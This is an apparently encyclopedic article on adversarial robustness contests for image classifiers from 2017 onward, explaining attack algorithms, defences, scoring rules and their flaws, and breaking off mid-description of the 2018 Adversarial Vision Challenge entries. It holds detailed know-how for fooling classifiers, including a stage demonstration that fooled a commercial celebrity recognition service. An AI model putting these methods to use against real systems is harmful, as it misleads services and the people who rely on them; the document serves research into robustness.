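# Adversarial robustness competitions after the NIPS 2017 contest

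## The 2017 contest and the weaknesses its successors addressed

In adversarial robustness competitions, some teams write programs that fool machine-learning models, and other teams build models meant to resist those programs. Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, organised the contest that set the pattern in 2017 for NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The task was image classification, in which a program had to identify the subject of a photograph from a thousand categories. Three contests in 2018 kept parts of this design and changed others, largely because of questions the 2017 results had left open.

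### Adversarial examples, distances and access

An adversarial example is an input made or chosen so that a model gets it wrong although a person would not. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) show a photograph of a king penguin that the neural network VGG labels correctly, beside a copy that looks the same but that VGG labels a chihuahua. The difference between the two images, called the perturbation, is so faint here that they had to magnify it tenfold to show it.

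These contests often use two measures of a perturbation's size. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The two measures can rank a pair of perturbations in opposite orders. For example, a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Raising every value by 4 gives an L∞ distance of 4 and an L2 distance of about 2,070, while changing a single value by 200 gives 200 on both measures. Contest rules usually cap one of the two distances, and the cap is written ε (epsilon).

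The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the code and the weights. With VGG on their own machine, they can compute the gradient, which measures how fast the model's error changes as each pixel value in the penguin photograph increases. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, uses the gradient once and moves every value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

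An attacker without access to VGG can use a transfer attack, doing the same computation on substitute networks and hoping that VGG makes the same mistake on the altered penguin. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), the organisers' account of the 2017 contest, puts the share of adversarial examples that transfer from one model to another at anywhere from a few per cent to almost 100%.

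In a decision-based attack, the attacker can send images to the model but gets back only a label. They might start from a picture that VGG already classifies as a chihuahua, change it in small steps to look more like the penguin photograph, and keep each step that leaves the label unchanged. In December 2017, two months after the contest's final deadline, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presented the first effective attack of this kind on large networks and natural photographs.

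### The 2017 rules

The contest had three tracks. Entrants in the untargeted track wrote a program that altered images so that an unknown classifier would mislabel them. In the targeted track, the program had to make the classifier give a wrong label that the organisers chose. Entrants in the defence track submitted a classifier. The organisers collected photographs that were in no public dataset, so that nobody could have tuned a model to them. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round.

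A program received images in batches of 100 and had 500 seconds for each batch. It also received that batch's ε, an L∞ limit between 4 and 16. The organisers' published procedure draws ε from 4, 8, 12 and 16, though one team prepared for all thirteen whole numbers in the range. If an attack exceeded the limit, the organisers clipped the image to fit. They ran all the attacks first and then ran every defence on every resulting image, so an attack program could not query the defences.

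A defence earned one point for each altered image that it labelled correctly. Kurakin and colleagues give the score of a defence d as

Score(d) = 1 / (|A| · N) × Σₐ Σₖ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

where A is the set of attacks, N the number of images, Iₖ the k-th image and yₖ its true label; the square brackets count 1 if the equation inside them holds and 0 otherwise. It is a plain average over all attacks and all images. Attacks earned their points the same way, averaged over defences: an untargeted attack for each wrong label, a targeted one only for the chosen label. The final round drew 107 defences, 91 untargeted attacks and 65 targeted attacks.

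### How the leading entries worked

A team from Tsinghua University, TsAIL, won all three tracks. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe its attack. They began from a known trade-off. A single gradient step is crude, and often fails even against the network that supplied the gradient. Many small steps nearly always fool that network, but the result fits its peculiarities so closely that it transfers badly. Their remedy was to let each step depend on the steps before it:

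gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the error J at the current image xₜ, scales it to a standard size and adds it to a running total g, in which μ sets the weight of earlier gradients. The attacker then changes every pixel value by a small amount α in the direction of the total's sign. With T steps, α is ε/T, so the image stays within the permitted range. The running total reduces the influence of directions that work only on one network at one step. Adversarial images computed on Inception v3 fooled a different network, Inception v4, 28.2% of the time with the one-step attack, 22.8% with the ordinary many-step attack and 48.8% with the momentum version. For an L2 limit, the attacker moves the image along the total itself, scaled to unit length.

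For the contest, the team ran its attack for ten steps against eight networks at once, averaging their logits, the raw class scores a network computes before converting them to probabilities. An image that fools all eight is more likely to fool a ninth. Four of the eight had been trained on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. The entry fooled the defences 78.2% of the time on average, against 34.6% for the organisers' best sample attack. In targeted attacks, the team saw no transfer between networks, so it aimed at public networks that the defenders were likely to have used, and won with a score of 40.2%.

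The winning defence puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to clean each image. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, first trained a denoiser to make the cleaned image match the original pixel by pixel. It removed much of the perturbation but hardly helped the classifier. On images attacked at ε = 16 with gradients from the classifier itself, accuracy was 14.4% without a defence and 13.8% with the denoiser. The small remaining noise grew from layer to layer inside the classifier until it changed the answer, an effect they call error amplification.

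The team therefore trained the denoiser to reduce the difference between the classifier's responses to the original and cleaned images near the top of the network, rather than the difference between their pixels. In the version that compares logits, accuracy on the same attacked images rose to 69.2%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 76.7% to 76.2%. The cleaned images had more pixel noise than the attacked ones, so the denoiser was partly adding a helpful perturbation of its own. The contest entry compared features from the last convolutional layer, just below the logits. It averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser trained on 14 kinds of attack, and scored 95.3%.

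Xie and colleagues came second in defence with a method that needs no training. Their program enlarges each 299-pixel-wide image to a random size below 331 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame and fills the border with zeros. That gives 12,528 possible versions of an image. They reasoned that a perturbation from a many-step attack fits one exact arrangement of pixels, so a small shift is enough to spoil it. In the contest, they put these random steps before an adversarially trained network, mirrored some of the images and averaged the network's predictions over 30 random versions. This defence scored 92.4%, while the network alone, which the organisers supplied as a baseline, scored 77.3% and would have placed 56th.

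The fourth-placed defence smoothed each image with a two-by-two median filter before passing it to several adversarially trained networks. The fourth-placed untargeted attack stayed within the time limit by using a network trained in advance to turn a clean image into an adversarial one in a single pass.

### What the scores could not settle

The figure of 95.3% does not show that the problem was nearly solved, because no attacker had been able to tailor an attack to the particular defence. In *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, the proposal for one of the successor contests, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued that resisting such unspecific attacks is much simpler than resisting attacks on a particular model. Alexey Kurakin, the first author of the organisers' chapter on the 2017 contest, co-wrote this proposal. The chapter had already acknowledged that filters and denoisers as a class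 had failed white-box tests, and it claimed "reasonable" robustness only when the attacker has no access to the model.

The chapter also described gradient masking, in which a defence hides the gradients an attack follows, so the attack fails even though images that fool the model still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how common this was. The three researchers examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference, whose inventors claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on some form of masking, and the researchers defeated six of those completely and one partially.

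Random resizing and padding was one of the six. Xie and colleagues had tested it against attackers who prepared for 21 fixed arrangements, and had called an attack on all 12,528 "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged the gradients over a fresh random sample of arrangements at every step, which produced a perturbation that worked across the whole distribution. With an L∞ limit of about 8, they reduced the accuracy of Inception v3 from 32.8%, the lowest that Xie and colleagues had reported for it, to zero, even though they counted an attack as a success only if the model was wrong ten times out of ten. Their test used ordinary Inception v3, however, while the 2017 entry had an adversarially trained network behind its random layers. In the earlier 21-arrangement test, that combination kept 86.1% accuracy under the strongest many-step attack, compared with 62.9%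 for ordinary Inception v3 with random layers. The break therefore shows that the random layers add little by themselves against an informed attacker, but it does not measure the accuracy of the full entry.

Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of masked gradients, such as a transfer attack that does better than a white-box one. Researchers then began treating a defence as proven sound if it showed none of these signs. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, particularly for defences that inject random noise, because the five signs do not cover every case.

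The denoiser failed for a simpler reason, because attackers could compute gradients directly through it. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, took the code and trained models that Liao and colleagues had released and ran a standard many-step attack through the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy dropped to 0% at an L∞ limit of 4, the smallest used in the 2017 contest, and targeted attacks succeeded every time. Liao and colleagues had reported good "white-box" results, but they computed those attacks on the classifier alone, which assumes an attacker unaware of the denoiser. They acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" would be the right word.

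Researchers disagree about whether white-box failures count against the 2017 contest, which never allowed white-box attacks. Sharma, Le and Alzantot, who later won both attack tracks of a successor contest, wrote in *CAAD 2018* (2018) that the 2017 scores were still good evidence of robustness to the transfer attacks that existed at the time. Athalye and Carlini answer that any serious attacker will consider that a defence may be in place, and that in their experience defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box ones too. Brendel and colleagues take a position between the two, regarding full access to a deployed system's gradients as unrealistic but access to its answers as normal. On any of these views, the 2017 ranking measured resistance to the transfer attacks of autumn 2017 rather than robustness in general.

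Those attacks also had little time, as the limit worked out to five seconds per image. The winning untargeted attack took ten steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 and do not consider it meaningful to limit an attacker to fewer than several thousand.

The organisers themselves exposed the trouble with averages. After the contest they computed each defence's accuracy against the single attack that hurt it most.

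| Rank | Defence | Average score | Score against its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TsAIL (denoiser) | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim (random resizing and padding) | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko (median filter) | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The defence with the best worst-case score finished 24th. This is unsurprising, since the raw point totals imply that 145 attacks counted towards the defence scores, so an attack that beat a defence on every image would have lowered its score by less than 0.7 of a percentage point. A real attacker would use that attack. Even the worst-attack column is lenient, because it assumes the attacker uses one method for all images. If one attack fools a defence on half the images and a second attack fools it on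 the other half, both columns show 50%, yet an attacker with both methods can fool it on every image. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommended scoring each image by the attack that does best on it.

The remaining weakness was the L∞ limit. Kurakin and colleagues observed that a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone makes large changes to the background, but they described this as a drawback of adversarial training, not of their own rules. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) used this point to argue against norm limits altogether, since a small rotation of the image can also fool a classifier. Ian Goodfellow, another of the 2017 organisers, was a co-author of the paper.

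Three contests in 2018 each addressed one of these weaknesses. The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD), run by the hacking contest GeekPwn, kept the 2017 format but moved to all-or-nothing scoring, in which a defence earned credit for an image only if it labelled every attacker's version correctly. The NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge let attackers query the target model up to 1,000 times per image. Google's Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge dropped the limit on perturbations and allowed any image that people label unambiguously.

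## GeekPwn's CAAD contests: the 2017 rules with harsher scoring

GeekPwn, which held its 2018 events in Las Vegas and Shanghai, opened CAAD online in May 2018 and announced the results that October. According to a GeekPwn-sponsored article in TechNode (2018), Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, two organisers of the 2017 contest, directed it with Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley. GeekPwn (2018) reported nearly a hundred teams and $100,000 in prizes in its own press release. Technical reports by several entrants confirm most of the top places, but not these figures.

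### Rules and scoring

CAAD kept the three tracks of 2017 and again tested entries on secret photographs. The limit ε, which had varied between 4 and 16, was fixed at 32, an eighth of the range from black to white. Entrants knew this value in advance. Programs had 1,000 seconds to process 1,000 images, or one second per image instead of five, but they ran on a faster graphics processor. Because the 2017 entrants had to publish their code, everyone could start from the previous year's best programs.

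The scoring of defences changed more. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, the report of the team that won the defence track, call the new rule "all-or-nothing". In the notation of the 2017 formula, the score becomes

Score(d) = 1 / N × Σₖ Πₐ [ d(a(Iₖ)) = yₖ ]

The product over attacks replaces the average, so one wrong label reduces the credit for that image to zero.

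Suppose a defence labels 95% of the images correctly against each of 48 attacks, the number the 2018 defences faced. Under the 2017 rule it scores 95%, whichever images it gets wrong. Under the new rule it scores 95% only if all 48 attacks succeed on the same images. If its failures are independent across attacks, it scores 0.95⁴⁸, or about 8.5%. If 20 of the attacks each succeed on a separate 5% of the images, it scores zero.

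A defence can therefore never score higher than its accuracy against the attack that fools it most often. Adding another attack can lower the score but never raise it, so a result against 48 attacks is not comparable with a result against five.

### The winning attacks

Sharma, Le and Alzantot, competing as ysharma1126, won both attack tracks. They first tried the momentum attack that had won in 2017. They cut it from ten steps to seven to meet the new time limit against the same eight networks. It placed only seventh in the development round.

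For the untargeted track, Sharma and colleagues switched to an adversarial transformation network, a type of pre-trained attack network that had come fourth in 2017. The team iwiwi had published one after the 2017 contest, in *nips17 adversarial attack*. Sharma and colleagues seem to have reused it, since they mention that they lacked the resources to train one for the targeted track. The network produced perturbations of at most 16, so they doubled them. This works for an untargeted attack, which only has to push the image away from its true label, whereas a targeted attack needs a more exact direction.

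Their tests on 1,000 development images gave the following shares of wrong labels. The momentum attack did not use NASNet as a substitute network, so the NASNet column shows how well the attack transfers to an unfamiliar model. The two 2017 defences were easier targets because they contained networks that the attacks had used.

| Attack | NASNet | 2017 winner (denoiser) | 2017 runner-up (random resizing) |
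|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| One gradient step, one network | 33.9% | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| Momentum, eight networks, seven steps | 92.9% | 69.9% | 71.5% |
| Transformation network | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |

Other entrants, Dong, Zhang and Yu, used the same idea in *Powerful None-Access Black-Box Attack Based on Adversarial Transformation Network* (2018). During training, they added random noise to the altered images before passing them to the network under attack, so the attack network had to find perturbations that survive some disturbance. With the noise, the share of images that fooled two adversarially trained networks, neither of them used in training, rose from 58% to 83% for one and from 47% to 80% for the other. They report second and third place in the untargeted track, but GeekPwn lists Labmem2018 and TSAIL in those places, and neither of the team names they mention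 is in GeekPwn's top five.

Targeted attacks were harder, since the 2017 winner's had not transferred. Sharma and colleagues found that even 1,000 steps of the momentum attack produced the chosen label on NASNet only 0.52% of the time. They then tried randomly resizing and padding the image before each step, a technique from the 2017 runner-up's defence. This worked, but only with far more steps than the ten they had time for.

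To solve this, they smoothed the gradient before each step. A Gaussian filter replaced every value with a weighted average of the values around it, so that neighbouring pixels tended to move together. The table shows how often each version produced the chosen label. The first column gives results for a network that the attacks used directly.

| Attack | Adversarially trained Inception ResNet v2 | NASNet | 2017 winner | 2017 runner-up |
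|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, 10 steps | 87.4% | 0.12% | 0% | 0.05% |
| With random resizing, 10 steps | 17.9% | 0.86% | 0.05% | 17.6% |
| With random resizing, 1,000 steps | 91.7% | 71.5% | 68.9% | 90.5% |
| With smoothing, 10 steps | 82.4% | 29.6% | 62.9% | 45.3% |
| With both, 10 steps | 72.7% | 45.9% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The final entry used both methods against all five adversarially trained networks that were public at the time, with random resizing in only half of the steps.

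Sharma and colleagues wrote that they did not understand well why smoothing is so effective. The team NorthwestSec, which came third in the targeted track with its own smoothed attack, offered an explanation in its technical report. According to a summary on the Chinese blog site CSDN, the team thought that adversarially trained networks have very uneven gradients, with many small dips where an attack gets stuck, and that smoothing removes the dips.

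*Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017* describes an entry by toshi-k that smoothed its gradients a year earlier and came fifth in the untargeted track. In the targeted track, toshi-k found that smoothing sometimes made the attack worse, and finished ninth. The higher limit of 32 may have made smoothing more effective at CAAD, since it leaves more room for a less precise perturbation, but Sharma and colleagues report no targeted results at the old limits.

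### A defence fitted to one attack

The same team's defence came third. It kept only the two most significant bits of each pixel value, which reduces 256 levels of brightness to four, and passed the result to the five public adversarially trained networks. Sharma and colleagues reasoned that this would remove any perturbation of up to 32. That is not strictly true, because each of the four levels covers 64 values, and a perturbation of 32 can still move a pixel from one level to the next, for example from 50 to 82.

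This defence labelled 39.6% of the images correctly against the momentum attack but only 2.0% against the team's own transformation network. Under all-or-nothing scoring, that network alone would have limited the defence's score to about 2%, even if every other attack had failed. Adding random noise to the images raised accuracy against the network to 23.8%.

The team's own attack, the transformation network, covers images with a pattern of interlocking pieces, and classifiers tend to label the result "jigsaw puzzle" whatever the photograph shows. The team therefore changed its defence to output its second choice whenever the first was "jigsaw puzzle". Accuracy against the transformation network rose to 42.0%, and the other test results did not change. The defence now mislabels real jigsaw puzzles that it would otherwise have classified correctly, but they are only one category in a thousand.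 Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the improvement depended on perfect knowledge of the attack. The patch shows that an entrant could gain from the new scoring by fixing a weakness to a single known attack, without making the model more robust in general.

### The winning defence

A team from Facebook AI Research and Johns Hopkins University won the defence track with a classifier that scored 50.6% against the 48 attacks. TSAIL, the overall winner of 2017, came second with 40.8%. All other entries, including the third-placed one, scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%.

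The winning team combined very large-scale adversarial training with a change to the network. At every training step, they ran a 30-step targeted attack with ε = 16 on the current version of the network, then updated its weights using only the altered images. This took about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors for their standard network, ResNet-152. Sharma and colleagues had called adversarial training computationally impractical on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and had relied on networks that others had released.

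The change to the network concerned its feature maps, the grids of numbers in which each layer records where a pattern occurs in the image. Xie and colleagues noticed that a faint perturbation of the pixels causes strong activity in parts of these maps where the photograph shows nothing relevant. Instead of cleaning the image first, as the 2017 winner did, they put denoising blocks inside the classifier and trained them together with the rest of it. The best version of the block uses non-local means, an older technique from image processing:

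yᵢ = (1 / C(x)) × Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) · xⱼ

Here xᵢ stands for the features at position i, f gives a larger weight to positions with similar features, and C(x) scales the weights. Each position thus receives an average over the whole map, weighted toward similar positions. Averaging tends to cancel out stray activity, but it can also remove useful detail. The block therefore passes the average through a small trainable layer and adds it to the original features, so the network can learn how much cleaning to apply. Removing the small layer reduced accuracy against a 100-step white-box attack from 45.5% to 36.8%, and the network did not train without adding the original features.

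To separate the effect of training from that of denoising, the team ran the five best attacks of 2017 on ImageNet photographs, with ε = 32 and all-or-nothing scoring.

| Defence | Score |
|---|---|
| 2017 winner (denoiser) | 0.04% |
| ResNet-152 with adversarial training | 43.1% |
| The same, with four blocks that do no denoising | 44.1% |
| The same, with four denoising blocks | 46.4% |
| The same, with denoising after every residual block | 49.5% |

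The 2017 winner's score fell from 95.3% to 0.04% in the retest, but the scoring, ε and the photographs had all changed. Its inventors had trained it for perturbations of up to 16, so the retest does not show how much of the drop comes from the scoring. The two most damaging of the five attacks were the 2017 entries of iwiwi and toshi-k, and without them the score was 13.4%. Sharma and colleagues won with later forms of both techniques, a transformation network like iwiwi's and gradient smoothing like toshi-k's.

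Adversarial training accounts for most of the winning result. Denoising added at most 6.4 points, and some of that may come from the extra layers. Four blocks without any denoising added one point, and the team did not report a version in which none of the blocks denoised. Part of the gain may also be better recognition in general rather than resistance to attack, because the denoising network classified 65.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, against 62.3% for the adversarially trained ResNet-152. Both figures are far below the 79% that such networks reach with ordinary training.

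The attackers' choice of substitute networks probably also helped the winner. Sharma and colleagues aimed their attacks at public networks, whereas Xie and colleagues had trained their own, much stronger network, which nobody else could copy or practise on.

### White-box tests of the winning defence

Unlike the 2017 winners, Xie and colleagues tested their defence against attackers who could compute gradients through the whole defence. Under a 2,000-step attack with ε = 16, ResNet-152 with four denoising blocks labelled 42.6% of the images correctly, compared with 39.2% without the blocks. The contest entry, a larger network of a different design, labelled 40.4% correctly under a 100-step attack.

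These attacks were limited, however, because each steered the image towards one wrong label picked at random from the thousand categories. For a photograph of a dog, that label might be a teapot, although a similar breed would be much easier to reach. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) tested the denoising model with an untargeted white-box attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. The model's accuracy fell to 7.5% at ε = 16, and every other method in the comparison also ended below 8%. At ε = 4 the denoising model kept 38.9%, slightly less than the 39.7% of ordinary adversarial training, while the paper's new training method reached 47%. On this evidence, denoising gave no advantage over good adversarial training against untargeted attacks.

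*A Hamiltonian Monte Carlo Method for Probabilistic Adversarial Attack and Learning* (2020) also tests targeted attacks on the winning team's published models, again with ε = 16. After 100 steps, a standard attack produced the chosen label on 31.0% of the images for adversarially trained ResNet-152 and on 27.7% for the version with denoising. A new attack, which explores many possible perturbations instead of improving a single one, raised these figures to 35.1% and 31.5%. Denoising did help here, lowering both attacks' success rates by about three and a half points.

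The models therefore had some real robustness, unlike the 2017 denoiser. But the contest's 50.6% measures only resistance to transfer attacks. An informed attacker using half the permitted perturbation did far more damage than 48 uninformed attackers combined.

### The live contests in Las Vegas and Shanghai

GeekPwn also staged CAAD as a live event, first on 10 August 2018 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. LG_Cat's advance notice on the Hak5 forum describes six rounds. In each, every team received an unseen photograph and had to alter it so that another team's classifier would give it a label chosen by the judges. The classifiers also had to pass an accuracy test, presumably to stop teams from winning with a model that resisted attacks but recognised little.

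Six teams took part and TSAIL won, according to a machine-translated article reposted by Alibaba Cloud (2018). The teams could not see their opponents' models or the labels those models returned, so they again depended on transfer. TSAIL reused its momentum attack. According to the CSDN summary, NorthwestSec came second. A recorded talk from GeekPwn's *CAAD VILLAGE*, in the video archive of the German library TIB, confirms that the wider event took place, but not who won the contest.

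The Shanghai final followed on 24 October. According to GeekPwn, the winners were Yuxin Wu and Cihang Xie, both from the team behind the best online defence. They competed as IYSWIM, the name of the second-placed defence of 2017. OWLET came second and TSAIL third. On stage, Wu and Xie also altered a picture of the host, Jiang Changjian, so that Amazon's celebrity recognition service identified him as Arnold Schwarzenegger.

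The only source for the Amazon result is GeekPwn's release. The 2020 paper on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo attacks gives some idea of how reliable the method was. According to the paper, the CAAD face attack alters a picture until a face recognition network on the attacker's own computer represents it much like a picture of the target person. On ten pairs of faces with ε = 16, this approach fooled Clarifai's recognition service three times but never fooled Amazon's or Microsoft's. The paper's own attack succeeded eight times against Clarifai, twice against Amazon and once against Microsoft. Ten pairs are few, and the services may have changed since 2018, so the test does not refute the demonstration. But it suggests that one success on stage is weak evidence of how often such an attack would work.

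GeekPwn promised to continue with new forms of competition. Whether it held the online contest again after 2018 is unclear.

### Later contests with a similar design

Alibaba (2019) proposed the contest closest to the CAAD format, for IJCAI, a large AI conference. It had the same three tasks of untargeted attack, targeted attack and defence, but used 110,000 product images in 110 categories instead of general photographs. Alibaba presented the e-commerce images as its innovation. It referred only to "previous competitions" and did not say its contest was based on the 2017 contest or CAAD.

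A 2025 contest at IJCB, a biometrics conference, differed even more from the 2017 contest. *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes two tracks, one for detecting altered face images and one for recognising people despite the alterations. Entrants submitted only defences. The organisers made all the attacks on a substitute network and gave entrants examples of ten methods to train on, including the momentum attack from 2017. The hidden test used four methods, three of them new to the entrants. The organisers do not present the contest as a successor to the 2017 one either.

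The best system in the recognition track blurred each image slightly before passing it to a standard face recognition network. This worked well against a gradient attack meant to make one person pass for another, which succeeded only 6.1% of the time. But the system did poorly against two attacks that don't use gradients. It failed to match 71.1% of the people it should have recognised when the organisers laid a grid of black lines over each face, and 81.8% when the most significant bits of the pixel values were altered.

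The ranking combined the overall error rate with the attacks' overall success rate, so a system could still win despite a severe weakness to one attack, as in 2017. Attackers also had no chance to adapt to the blurring, and adaptive attacks had defeated the 2017 denoiser.

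## The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge: attackers may query the model

CAAD kept the 2017 rule that attackers could not test their images on the model they were attacking. The organisers of the Adversarial Vision Challenge, which ran from July to November 2018, regarded this rule as the main weakness of the 2017 contest. Brendel and colleagues argued, by comparison with cryptography, that the real test of a defence is whether it survives attacks designed specifically against it.

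Three of the organisers had already gone to the opposite extreme with their Robust Vision Benchmark, online since August 2017, which gave attackers a model's gradients and its confidence scores (the probabilities it assigns to the possible labels). The organisers thought this access helped to measure robustness but did not represent a realistic security threat. Defenders can also easily mask both kinds of information. As a middle course, the new contest let an attack program send the model up to 1,000 images of its own making for each photograph, and the program received only a label for each image it sent.

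### The Boundary Attack

Several entries built on the organisers' own Boundary Attack, the decision-based attack presented in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. The attack works as follows:

1. For an untargeted attack, the program starts from random noise that the model does not give the photograph's label. For a targeted one, it starts from any picture that the model assigns to the target class.
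2. It adds a small random change, adjusted so that the new image is exactly as far from the original as the old one. This is a sideways step.
3. It queries the model. If the label is still the desired one, it moves the image slightly towards the original and queries again.
4. If the label survives this second step too, it keeps the new image. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one and draws a new random change.

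The program also adjusts the size of its steps. Close up, the boundary between two labels is nearly flat, so about half of all short sideways steps should stay on the desired side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

Because the Boundary Attack uses no gradients, masking them does not stop it. Defensive distillation, for example, is a training method that makes gradients vanish. In tests on networks trained this way, a one-step gradient attack failed completely, but the Boundary Attack still found small perturbations.

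Its drawback is that it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge when attacking the network ResNet-50, more than a thousand times the contest's limit. Its perturbations become barely visible much sooner, but in the inventors' targeted example, people could clearly recognise the original subject, a cat, only after about 10,000 queries. Entrants therefore needed a far more efficient search.

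### Tracks and scores

The contest had the same three tracks as in 2017. Entrants trained their models on Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 pictures in 200 categories, each 64 by 64 pixels. The organisers chose it because they thought that full ImageNet would need too much computing power, and that the smaller pictures in CIFAR-10, another standard set, are often hard for people to recognise. They collected the test photographs themselves.

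Instead of setting a limit ε, they asked each attack for the smallest perturbation that works, measured by L2 distance. The scores are

ModelScore(m) = medianₛ minₐ d(s, ŝₐ(s, m))

AttackScore(a) = medianₛ,ₘ d(s, ŝₐ(s, m))

where s is a photograph, ŝₐ(s, m) the altered version that attack a finds for model m, and d the L2 distance between them. The organisers tested each model against the five best untargeted attacks and each attack against the five best models. A good model has a high score and a good attack a low one. If an attack failed, they recorded the distance from the photograph to a plain grey image instead.

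Suppose two attacks try to fool a model on three photographs and need the following distances.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| Attack B | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Smaller of the two | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The model's score is the median of 3, 2 and 5, which is 3. Attack A alone would have given it a score of 5, and attack B alone a score of 6. As in CAAD's all-or-nothing scoring, the most effective attack on each photograph decides the result.

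The organisers chose the median so that a few extreme values could not distort the score, but the median also hides weaknesses. If the distance for photograph 2 fell from 2 to almost nothing, the score would still be 3. A model can therefore score well even if invisible changes fool it on nearly half of the photographs.

### No memory and no randomness

Every model had to be stateless, meaning that it classified each image independently of earlier ones. Otherwise it could have stored the unaltered photograph when an attack first submitted it, then given the same label to every similar image that followed. The organisers planned to check that a model's outputs did not depend on the order of the queries.

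Models also had to be deterministic, always giving the same label to the same image. This ruled out the random resizing and padding that came second in 2017. Random answers would also have made the score ambiguous, since an image could fool the model on one query and not on the next. Fixed noise was still allowed, and one of the organisers' sample models used it.

Both rules focused the contest on the classifier itself. A company that runs an image recognition service can do what the rules forbade. For example, it could block a customer who submits a thousand nearly identical pictures. The results therefore provide little evidence about how well a complete system with such monitoring would resist attacks.

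### The cost of testing everything

When attacks can query the model, each attack has to run separately against each model, which was not necessary in 2017. Testing 100 attacks against 100 models on 200 photographs, with 1,000 queries per photograph, requires two billion queries. Each query was allowed to take up to 40 milliseconds, so a full evaluation could take about 925 days on one graphics processor.

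The organisers used elimination rounds instead. They ran every attack against every model on 10 photographs and kept the better half of the models and attacks, then tested those on 20 photographs and halved them again. They continued until 10 models and 10 attacks were left, which they tested on all 200 photographs. In the same example, this takes at most 82 days of computing. The first round takes about 46 of those days, yet it can eliminate an entry based on only 10 photographs.

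The results chapter, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2020 with the leading entrants, shows several departures from the original proposal.

| | Proposal | Contest |
|---|---|---|
| Secret test photographs | 4,500 | 600 |
| New selection of the top five | Every two weeks | Twice before the final |
| Submissions per track and day | 1 | 5 |
| Pause for each evaluation | 48 hours | 72 hours |
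| Model without any defence, as a baseline | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 |
| Opening date | 2 July | 18 July |

The figure of 600 is doubtful, because the chapter also describes two development rounds with 200 different photographs each and a final with 500 new ones. Selecting the top five less often probably mattered most. The organisers wanted attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, but entrants could test their work only against the same five opponents for weeks at a time.

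### The leading attacks

The defence track drew 352 participants, the untargeted track 96 and the targeted track 63. Together they made well over three thousand submissions.

| Place | Defence | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU |
| 2 | Wilson | csy530216 | ttbrunner |
| 3 | JeromeR | Petuum-CMU | JeromeR |

JeromeR, a team of two from the engineering school ÉTS in Montreal, used substitute networks to choose a direction and queries to find the right distance. For each of eleven networks, the program computed one perturbation with a one-step attack from the fast gradient sign method family and another with the team's own attack, DDN. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (Rony, Hafemann and colleagues, 2018) reports that DDN finds very small L2 perturbations in as few as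 100 steps. The program kept only the direction of each perturbation. It moved the photograph further and further in that direction until the target model's label changed, then narrowed down the point of change by binary search. Finally, it improved the best result with the Boundary Attack.

Six of the eleven networks were adversarially trained, and the team found that directions from these six transferred better. In targeted attacks, the method often failed to find an adversarial image, and the program then returned an ordinary training image of the target class.

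Petuum-CMU, a team from the company Petuum and Carnegie Mellon University, relied even more on transfer. Its program ran three gradient attacks on substitute networks and submitted the smallest perturbation that fooled the target. The team reports that substitutes work best when they have good accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack.

The other two teams improved the random search. Yinpeng Dong, whose momentum attack had won in 2017, and Shuyu Cheng formed the team csy530216. Their evolutionary attack drew 300 random numbers at each step instead of the 12,288 that a full image requires. It enlarged this coarse pattern to 40 by 40 pixels and placed it in the middle of the image, where the main object usually is. It also recorded which changes had succeeded and varied those parts of the pattern more strongly in later steps.

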